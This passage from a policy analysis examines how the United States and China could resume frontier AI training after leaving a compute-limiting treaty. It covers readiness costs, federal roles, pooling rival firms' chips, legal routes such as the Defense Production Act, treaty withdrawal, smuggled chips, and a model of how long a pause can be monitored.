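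### What companies could keep ready, and who would pay

The proposed treaties do not clearly stop a company from holding land, permits and contracts, some of which are cheap. An option to buy a site costs a small fraction of the site's price, and a manufacturer may hold a production slot for a deposit.

Grid rights are more expensive to keep. Since 2025, AEP Ohio, a utility in the Columbus area, has made new large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Air permits for large sources normally lapse if the owner does not start building within 18 months, so a company would have to build or keep renewing its permits.

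A finished data center without chips would cost too much for most companies to hold on the chance that the treaty ends. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At an 8 percent annual cost of capital, holding the other $14 billion of a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.1 billion a year. If the treaty had a 5 percent chance of ending each year, and the site would then let the company start a year sooner and earn an extra $11 billion, the expected gain would be $550 million a year. That is about half the holding cost, before subtracting the expense of running the site.

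Staying ready to restart training costs a company much less if it can use the site for permitted inference, because customers then pay for the building and the power. The company needs to spend only a little extra, on things such as faster network links and a crew that practices on small training runs. This is the main reason to expect a private restart to be quick if the treaty allows inference to grow and slow if it does not.

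Washington could pay for the extra readiness, much as it already does with shipping. The Maritime Security Program pays owners more than $5 million a year for each of about 60 American-flagged commercial ships, and in return the military can use the ships in a war or emergency. A similar contract with a data-center owner would be cheap by AI standards. But China would very likely treat it as preparation for breakout, and might ask that the treaty forbid it.

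### The case for federal leadership

The strongest argument for putting Washington in charge is that private investors, worried about a second treaty, might not invest otherwise. A federal promise to buy computing time or cover the losses from a new ban would reassure them, much as public ownership of aircraft factories did in the 1940s.

Federal demand is now far too small to lead an American restart. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with xAI was worth up to $200 million, less than 1 percent of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. Federal loans are larger but mostly go to energy. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power.

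Security is a better reason for a federal role than money is. According to IFP, companies protect themselves poorly against spies because each fears that doing more would slow it down relative to its competitors. A restart would make that fear worse. If China stole the finished model's weights, the American lead would disappear, however quickly the companies had trained it. The government could require the same protection from every company, so that none would fall behind the others by complying.

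A federal coordinator could also decide who got scarce equipment first. Companies cannot easily settle this among themselves, since the ones that waited would lose customers. The government has the legal power to set these priorities, but setting them well requires knowing which project is most likely to succeed, and no federal agency has trained a frontier model. Companies with good lobbyists would have an advantage in getting equipment.

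### What Washington has done so far

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies said they would invest $500 billion over four years. The federal government contributed no money, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help them build. He was endorsing a project already under way, since Epoch's satellite record shows that crews had begun clearing land in Abilene almost eight months earlier.

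Stargate has since made progress without becoming a federal program. Epoch AI reviewed its seven American sites in 2026 and found that there was still enough time to finish them by 2029. It also warned about financing, equipment and local opposition, including a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. After a public outcry, the company said it was not seeking a guarantee, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

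The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a federally led AI project. On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and to train AI models for science on it. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one research problem. In December, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed agreements to take part.

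Genesis would help a restart mostly by giving the government practice at working with these companies. It might also provide some hardware. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to be built at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle. By Epoch's conversion for similar chips at Colossus 1, Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s, half the example cluster. But it is meant for scientific research, and Washington would again rely on companies for the chips and much of the expertise.

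The Trump administration has also bought shares in industrial companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants already promised to the chipmaker. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the stake gives it little power to direct Intel's work.

The Pentagon's July 2025 deal with the rare-earth miner MP Materials is more relevant. The Pentagon paid $400 million for preferred stock, guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product for ten years, and promised that all the magnets from a planned factory would have buyers. The company kept running the mine. A similar contract for AI could guarantee a minimum price for computing time if another treaty shut down the commercial market.

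A restart would probably look like this too, with companies choosing the sites and doing the training while Washington cleared obstacles and covered losses that private investors would not. The Memphis case has some of these features, since the Justice Department intervened for a company that had built the site with its own money. The October ruling shows that federal support does not remove every obstacle. If the chips had survived, Washington could wait to commit money until the first run was under way. Otherwise, someone would have to commit tens of billions of dollars before training could begin, and Washington's guarantees would matter from the start.

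### If companies or their employees refuse

A company-led restart depends on companies wanting to restart. Some might not, especially if the treaty had followed a serious accident or if developers still thought the next model was too dangerous. One company's refusal would not matter much, because a rival could take the opportunity, but it would matter if most of the experienced teams refused.

Employees have sometimes had outsized influence over their companies. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within five days. Both cases show that a company can struggle to act against its staff, though neither involved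 a refusal to train a model. A restart would depend on a few hundred people with unusual skills and many other job offers.

Pay and patriotism would persuade many employees to join a restart, particularly if China had left the treaty first. If Washington had left first, more of them might see the restart as reckless. Higher pay would not persuade many of those who objected on safety grounds, but a firm commitment to outside testing might.

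Government controls on releasing models could cause a less obvious delay, because they would not automatically end with the treaty. Washington showed it was willing to use export controls this way when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A company could lawfully train a new model without knowing whether it could sell it. Lenders would hesitate to finance the training run, and the government might be the only certain customer. A president who wanted companies to pay for the restart would have to tell them the release rules before they began training.

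## Could either country combine its rival AI firms into one project?

Either country could probably give one laboratory the use of several companies' chips within weeks. Merging the companies' models and research teams would take months, quite possibly longer than the training run. A combined project therefore works best when one laboratory leads and the others mostly lend it hardware.

### What pooling could gain

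Suppose four companies hold all of a country's frontier training chips, 500,000 H100s in total, and the largest company has 40 percent of them. Alone, it would need about 145 days for the example run of 10^27 operations. A pooled project would have 2.5 times as many chips (1 ÷ 0.4), so at equal efficiency the run would take about 58 days.

The real gain is smaller:

gain = chip multiple × share of chips that can join × (pooled utilization ÷ original utilization)

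If a quarter of the chips are too different or too far away to join, and slower links cut utilization from 40 to 32 percent, the speedup is 2.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.5. The run then takes about 97 days, saving 48. If the companies need more than 48 days to arrange the pool, the largest one would finish sooner by starting alone. It could also start alone and add borrowed chips later, which would require some retesting.

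For a run ten times as large, the same pool would save about 16 months, so even a slow negotiation would be worthwhile. Pooling also helps more when ownership is more scattered. If the largest company held only 20 percent of the chips, pooling all of them would provide five times as many as it had alone.

Partners can help without joining the training run. They could take over serving the lead laboratory's customers, which would free its inference chips for training. They could also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its scores. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, so distant sites with different chips can do much of it.

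### Chips that don't match

American companies train on at least three families of chips. Nvidia's use its CUDA software, Google's TPUs mostly use the JAX framework, and Amazon's Trainium chips use the Neuron software kit. The chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so a slower chip delays the others. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but the families also differ in memory, network links and how they round numbers, and small rounding differences can destabilize a long run.

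Anthropic uses all three chip families and still has trouble with them. In September 2025 it traced weeks of degraded answers from Claude to three overlapping bugs, one of them in the compiler for Google's chips. Those bugs affected finished models, but a similar fault during training could waste weeks of computing before anyone noticed.

China's mix of chips is harder to pool. Its companies own several generations of Nvidia chips alongside processors from Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, each with its own software. Chinese practitioners at a Shanghai conference in July told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that adapting models to domestic chips took up scarce engineering time. They also said companies still trained their frontier models largely on recent Nvidia hardware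 abroad. A pool could not count on that hardware after an open withdrawal.

Huawei has responded by building large identical systems. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips to work as one computer. Even if each chip matched an H100, building the example cluster would require connecting 61 of these systems.

Splitting training between distant sites also slows it. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, two sites with a link of 1.6 terabits a second needed 10 seconds to exchange updates. If each step takes 16 seconds of computing and the exchange cannot overlap with it, the chips work only 62 percent of the time. Utilization would fall from 40 percent to about 25 percent. Engineers can recover much of the lost time by exchanging updates less often, but they would want to test the method on smaller models first.

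### Days, months, or not at all

The times below are rough estimates for an experienced laboratory.

| Task | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a rival's Nvidia cluster | Days to weeks | Clearing customers' jobs and testing |
| Running a finished model on another family of chips | Weeks | Finding subtle errors |
| Linking several sites for one run | Weeks if the fiber exists, otherwise months | Bandwidth |
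| Moving training code to another family of chips | Months | Rewriting and debugging |
| Making one model from two firms' weights | Best avoided | The designs do not match |
| Merging research teams | Best avoided during the run | Different methods and rival leaders |

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, gives similar estimates. A government could reassign existing computing capacity in weeks if the receiving laboratory could run it. Improvements that depend on one model's architecture would transfer less easily, and much of the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads. Anthropic's quick deal for its rival's Colossus 1 site supports the hardware estimate.

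A model's weights are easy to copy but awkward to reuse. Another laboratory also needs the code that defines the model and divides text into pieces, and to continue the training it would want the original data and settings. Averaging the weights of two models with different designs does not produce a useful model. A laboratory could instead train its model on the other model's outputs, but starting from the better model is simpler.

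Research teams are even harder to combine. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and didn't release its first Gemini models until that December, even though the teams already shared an owner, a family of chips and much of their software. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals on very large pay packages, yet jhallard wrote in 2026 that it had not returned to the level of the top American laboratories. A government that needed to move quickly would do better to pick one team and send it a few specialists from the others.

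### Voluntary agreements in the United States

The fastest legal route to a combined project is an ordinary lease of computing power, which needs no special law. A rated order under the Defense Production Act might get a reluctant cloud company to supply that computing power. Antitrust risk grows when rivals decide together who will train models, what to release and how much to charge.

Section 708 of the Act exists for this kind of cooperation, and the Congressional Research Service lists it among the few provisions with no expiry date. Under the U.S. Code, the president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials and companies then write a voluntary agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), a government sponsor calls or approves every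 meeting in which the companies make decisions, and the companies must open their records to the attorney general and the chair of the FTC, the competition regulator.

In return, the companies get a limited defense against antitrust claims. Until 1975, the president could grant them outright immunity. Now a company has to prove in court that it followed the agreement and the rules. Since 1991, the U.S. Congress has also required active government supervision of the agreement. The defense probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws.

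These agreements can take months to put in place. President Trump authorized them for medical supplies on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency published a draft on May 19, and the agreement took effect on August 17, almost five months after the authorization. In the example above, the largest company could have trained the model alone in that time.

Trump opened the same route to munitions makers on June 11, 2026, with a finding in the Federal Register (2026). The finding was only four short paragraphs long, so this step need not slow the process. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the agreements would add to the Pentagon's existing dealings with contractors. For AI, officials could save months by drafting an agreement while the treaty was still in force, though companies could still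 decline to sign it.

### The slowdown lawsuit

A current case shows why companies would want this protection. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying users nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

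*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint centers on September 12, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself.

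Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman replied that the work did not have to wait for a waiver. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation, so the companies had little official protection.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove a binding agreement from public statements, and their theory would not fit a pool formed to train faster. But a pool would reduce competition among its members, and customers could sue over prices or a narrower choice of models. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can usually recover three times their losses. The Section 708 defense might not cover early talks, since the 2020 draft excluded anything a company did before joining. Cautious lawyers would tell executives not to discuss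 a pool until the government had set one up.

### Buying or taking the companies

Washington could also seek control of AI companies by buying stakes in them. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the government owns stakes in 40 companies, and regards them as bids for control. Masnick (2026) reports in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* that Trump planned to discuss stakes with the heads of AI companies, and that OpenAI was considering giving up 5 percent. A stake of that size would not let the government order a company to hand its chips to a rival. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) distinguishes ownership that shares out AI's profits from ownership that strengthens public oversight. Pooling the companies' resources would require the second kind, or a contract written for the purpose.

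Washington could also use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation, but the steel seizure case showed that a president needs authority from Congress to take property. Congress has given that authority for patents, through a law that lets the government use any patented invention while the owner can sue for compensation. But AI laboratories keep many of their methods as trade secrets. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government would have to compensate the laboratories for taking them. It would also need people who understood them.

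Somin argued in June 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders' plan to seize half of AI companies' stock would violate the Fifth Amendment (*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*). Paying full value for the stock would answer that objection but would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Congress could pass a new law, as it has for other industries. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railroads under a 1916 act and ran rival lines as one system. Congress settled the owners' compensation the following March. A standby law for AI, passed along with the treaty, could likewise let the government take over the firms first and settle compensation later. Drafting the law after withdrawal from the treaty might take longer than the training run.

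None of these routes could stop researchers from quitting. California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, as jhallard points out, so they could afford to quit. In the same essay, jhallard suggests that researchers' leverage may shrink as AI automates more of the research. A government could control a laboratory that depended on 15 executives and many AI agents much more easily than one that depended on 200 people.

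### How Beijing could do it

China's party-state could try to pool companies through shareholdings, mergers, national laboratories or shared computing platforms. Its stake in DeepSeek is probably too small to give it control. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments want shares in more AI start-ups, but that companies planning to do business abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. These companies would have less reason to resist if China had left a treaty and they had already lost access to foreign markets as a result.

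Beijing has the most practice at merging companies it already owns. In December 2014 the train makers CSR and CNR, which had been undercutting each other's bids abroad, announced a merger. They became CRRC, the world's largest train maker, on June 1, 2015. The merger took five months even though the state owned both companies and they had been one organization until 2000.

Other proposed mergers have failed. The chip designer Hygon and the server maker Sugon, both with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a merger in May 2025 but dropped the plan in December. In 2021 the market regulator blocked a merger of two private game-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu, because it would have strengthened Tencent. Beijing could decide in a day to allow such mergers in AI, but the companies would still need months to integrate.

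A national laboratory could be a neutral host for a joint project by rival firms. In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei to train a language model of 200 billion parameters on about 2,000 Huawei chips, and with Baidu on another large model. But each project had one main corporate partner, and neither put China at the frontier. The national computing platform is less suited to hosting a joint project, because it does not combine scattered chips into one cluster.

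The Chinese firms most likely to be combined into one project compete fiercely. ByteDance undercut its rivals' prices for AI models in May 2024, and within a week Alibaba cut some of its own by up to 97 percent. On the first day of the Lunar New Year in January 2025, Alibaba released a model that it claimed beat DeepSeek's. That July, Huawei was accused in an anonymous analysis of basing a model on Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Alibaba also competes with Huawei in cloud services and designs its own chips, so it has commercial reasons not to depend on Huawei's chips.

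An order from national leaders could override this rivalry for a while. But a company that expected to compete again afterwards would have reason to contribute its older chips and keep its best engineers on its own projects. Graylin and colleagues found far fewer Chinese model makers than a year earlier, which would make a combined project easier to organize.

### What earlier pools achieved

People who want a national AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first test came 34 months later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion. University scientists worked together at Los Alamos, while industrial companies built and ran the plants. One of those companies, DuPont, took a fee of one dollar.

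Under Groves, the Manhattan Project developed several ways to enrich uranium and also made plutonium. In 1945 it fed partly enriched uranium from one process into the next. AI training runs are harder to chain together in this way. The project also had less trouble with rivalry, because there was no commercial market for atomic bombs. Scientists had fewer competing job offers than AI researchers have now, and most of them believed they were racing Nazi Germany.

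The wartime synthetic rubber program is a closer match because it involved competitors. Japan's advance threatened most of America's supply of natural rubber. On December 19, 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tire companies agreed to share patents and technical information. By March 1942 they had settled on a common recipe. The government paid for the plants, and companies ran them separately. Output of the main type rose from a few thousand tons in 1942 to more than 700,000 in 1945.

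The companies had to agree on a recipe that each could work from, but they didn't have to merge their teams or run a single factory. An AI pool could copy this by adopting one laboratory's model and code. But the economist Robert Solo judged that the program was good at production and poor at major invention, partly because companies had little to gain from ideas they would have to share.

SEMATECH had a similar problem in peacetime. Fourteen American chipmakers formed the consortium in 1987 to catch up with Japan, and the Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year, which the members matched. A 1984 law had reduced the antitrust damages that registered research ventures could face. But the members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so SEMATECH shifted toward improving the equipment they all bought. American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in 1993, though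 other causes contributed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members spent about $300 million a year less on their own research, probably because they duplicated less of it.

SEMATECH took years to have much effect, so it is a poor model for a restart. But it suggests that rival AI companies might willingly cooperate on security, chip testing or network software long before they shared their training methods.

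### Who wants a national project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of an American government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the project to start by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He argued that the government would not leave superintelligence to start-ups, and that companies could not protect it from Chinese spies.

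*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, examines how to set up such a project. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Interviews cannot prove such a broad claim, but the documented thefts they cite make the worry reasonable. They recommend a new data center with security built in from the start, and warn that replacing Chinese-made components would take years. This would be safer than combining the firms' work on existing chips, but much slower. Combining the work would also put the country's best research in one place, where a single theft could take all of it.

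*Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (Forethought, 2024), by contrast, tentatively opposes centralizing, mainly because whoever controlled the only project would have so much power. One project would reduce racing among American companies but might provoke China to race harder. It could also attract more determined spies, and governments can help protect several projects without merging them. The concern about power is weaker for a pool that lasts 58 days than for a permanent one, although governments often keep emergency arrangements longer than they promised.

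A government can gain control over AI companies without fully nationalizing them. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review, warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Some researchers instead expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains influence over companies that stay private. Wong and Shroff, writing in The Atlantic in 2026, described this as already under way through military contracts, board appointments and officials working inside the laboratories. They also reported that several senators had proposed requiring federal agencies to study nationalization, though lawyers saw serious constitutional obstacles to a full takeover.

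Supporters of the idea have different aims. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would have the government take over the two companies if investors gave up on them. That could happen during a long treaty, when the companies would also be cheaper to buy. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other executives in June that momentum favored nationalization. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both state ownership and central management.

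jhallard raises the most serious practical objection to a restart. A government choosing one laboratory may pick the most cooperative over the best, because cooperation is easier to see than quality. The other laboratories would then lose money and staff, and the chosen one would lose the competition that had kept it fast. Washington or Beijing could limit the damage by borrowing chips for one training run, paying their owners and setting a return date.

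## Which country would resume frontier training first, and under which treaty terms?

The United States would probably resume frontier training first if its chips had stayed installed, or if both countries had to make new ones. China might be first if the chips were in storage and the power and buildings they once used had gone to other users. After a cap of ten years or more, the two countries would be about equally likely to resume first.

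### What each country would start with

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. These figures imply about 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China. The totals are rough because the estimates come from different dates.

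China's stock is large enough for four clusters of 500,000, the size used in the example, but it is scattered. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports a search of the main Chinese hubs that found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 81,000. The largest American site has more than half as much computing power as all of China.

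### Four ways to restart

In each case below, both countries leave the treaty openly on the same day, without having to give notice, and aim to complete the example run of 10^27 operations. They start with today's chip stocks, except where chips have been destroyed or left to age under the treaty. The decision times are rounded from the 40 days for Washington and 10 for Beijing assumed earlier. Washington's is longer because Congress, courts and private owners can all intervene. Times marked with an asterisk are guesses or depend on guesses, and the others come from the run formula.

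| Situation at exit | Country | Decision | Rebuilding | Run | Total months | Reason for rebuilding and run times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips powered, doing permitted work | US | 1.5* | 1* | 2 | 4.5 | Clear customers' jobs and test one site of 500,000 |
| | China | 0.5* | 3* | 6* | 9.5 | Link the three largest sites, which are smaller and work less efficiently together |
| Chips stored, power and buildings reassigned | US | 1.5* | 12* | 2 | 15.5 | Buy out tenants or bring in turbines, then refit the halls |
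| | China | 0.5* | 9* | 2 | 11.5 | Take back power by order, then refit the halls |
| Chips destroyed, production stopped | US | 1.5* | 16.5* | 2 | 20 | Restart factories (12), make chips (0.5), install them (4) |
| | China | 0.5* | 28* | 2 | 30.5 | Restart factories (12), make chips (12), install them (4) |
| Ten-year cap, industry shrunken | US | 1.5* | 24* | 3* | 28.5 | Wait for chips and power; one failed start |
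| | China | 0.5* | 30* | 3* | 33.5 | Wait longer for chips; one failed start |

If the chips have kept running, the size of the largest cluster determines which country is first. The table assumes that China's three largest sites together hold 250,000 H100-equivalents and achieve 25 percent utilization when linked, as in the earlier two-site example. Even if Beijing made its decision and linked the sites overnight, China's six-month run would end six weeks after the American one. The run would take about a year on Horinger alone.

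State command matters most when the chips are in storage, because power and buildings then take the longest to arrange, and Beijing can reassign both by order. But China's four-month lead would disappear if an American company got its cluster running in eight months, the time xAI needed for the first phase of Colossus 2.

Beijing can also keep chips idle by order. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had allowed in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would make a bigger cluster than the one in the example. Beijing could release them with one approval, but they would still need data center space and electricity.

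If the chips are gone, state command can do little to replace them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The table assumes that idle factories need a year to restart, after which Huawei makes 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia 12.5 million. At those rates, China waits another year for its chips and the United States about two weeks. The table also allows four months for installation, the lag that Cottier and Bye assume between a chip's sale and its use. Orders from Beijing would not remove the shortage of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its expected domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

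The American figure depends on access to Taiwan's factories, and without them the United States might wait for years too. If the treaty had scrapped the factories as well as the chips, both countries could need the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest, and deciding a few months sooner would hardly matter.

The ten-year case is the most speculative. It assumes that each country needs a year to rebuild its team, which it can do while waiting for chips, and that a training run fails halfway and starts again. China gets its electricity back sooner, but this doesn't help while it waits for chips. If its chip industry had caught up during the treaty and could deliver in 24 months, China would finish in 27.5 months, one month ahead of the United States.

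### Who decides to leave

Plan A puts the chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Any such treaty therefore needs a workable exit procedure.

An American president can probably withdraw from a treaty without congressional approval. The Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't mention withdrawal. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over President Carter's decision to end the defense treaty with Taiwan, and later presidents have left several arms treaties without a vote. Congress tried to slow withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, with a 2019 law requiring that it be told 120 days before the United States gave notice of leaving. The Trump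 administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

Lifting domestic limits could take the United States longer than leaving the treaty. If Congress had written the compute cap into a statute, companies would still have to obey it after the treaty ended, unless the statute lapsed automatically. A court could also stop a company from training while it considered whether the cap still applied. Investors might rush to fund the restart, or they might hold back in case Washington signed another treaty.

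In China, the party leadership would decide and the legislature's standing committee would formally approve. The committee usually meets every two months, but in July 2023 it met on a day's notice to remove the foreign minister. The leadership has no opposition or independent court to overcome, but the case of the chips in Hong Kong suggests that central control does not guarantee a quick decision. Leaders who feared sanctions, or who had publicly praised the treaty, might hesitate for months.

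Friedman argues that state capacity varies by task, so a government that directs industry well may be poor at transparency. On that view, China would be better at organizing a restart than at convincing other countries that it was not preparing one.

The treaty's wording affects how other countries respond to a withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties usually forbids leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or all consent. A member may also cite a fundamental change in circumstances as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. If other governments rejected that argument, they might treat an open withdrawal as a violation, as the United Nations does with North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

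### Preparing before giving notice

China could probably hide early preparations better than the United States, because it could give secret orders to state firms, while an American project might appear in company accounts, utility hearings or the press. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and expect Beijing to cheat while courts and laws keep the United States compliant. Their main precedents are German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control. They acknowledge that other governments knew about the German violations and chose not to respond. Versailles is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of successful hiding.

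Large sites are harder to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power from the cooling equipment on its roofs. They used satellite photographs to judge which buildings were running, looking for water vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. China could hide software work, supplier contracts and small practice runs much more easily than a gigawatt of cooling.

Hidden chips would help more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate excludes cloud computing that Chinese customers rent abroad. *No Red Flags*, by the industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, roughly the power needed to run and cool a million H100s. If China left half of its smuggled chips off its treaty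 declaration, it might keep several hundred thousand out of storage. But trade records can expose smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

American companies have a different advantage, because much of their preparation could be lawful and public. A company could expand its inference sites and install faster networks for ordinary business reasons, perhaps without any request from the US government, and inspectors would struggle to prove that it was also preparing to train.

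Preparation can eliminate the delays for deciding and rebuilding, but it cannot shorten the training run without more or better chips. In the stored-chips case, six months of secret work would cut China's total time after notice from 11.5 months to 5.5. If the United States had done the same, it would need 9.5 months.

### How a pause shortens the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a country has to respond when its rival breaks a pause. In the model, a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed.

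The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. It progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, so diffusion slows. With constant research speeds:

catch-up time = ln(1 + diffusion ÷ own research) ÷ share of the gap diffusion closes each month

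If diffusion initially supplies 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research and closes 13.2 percent of the gap each month, the answer is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or 12 months. In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and chips accumulate.

In the model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause. The visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips to train with.

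| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, months | Detections a month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

The last column is the average rate at which monitoring must catch a cheater. At the start, a rate of 0.0319 means one detection every 31 months on average, or a 32 percent chance of catching the follower before it draws level. Even that rate is enough to deter cheating, because a caught cheater ends up in an open race that both countries want to avoid.

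Gan then works out how much monitoring each country would pay for. In the example, continued cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Each country therefore gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring costs 27 for each unit of the detection rate, so neither country would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 detections a month. The shortest response time at which the agreement can work is:

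critical window = ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would exceed the value of cooperation. Each month the leader needs to restart after detecting a breach shortens the workable treaty by about four months, so it would last until month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

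A follower catches up sooner when its computing power is closer to the leader's. At the start, a follower that is six months behind but has equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the agreement never works at the assumed cost. Halving that cost would allow the agreement to begin.

These dates all rest on assumed inputs. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, says no evidence guides the main national values, and chooses the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost makes the agreement last until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The assumed growth in computing power is easier to check. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds slightly slower growth than Gan assumes, and You, in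 *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. A treaty that limited chip production would slow the decline in catch-up time, and one that froze the stock of chips would stop the decline.

### When would a lead of two or three months matter?

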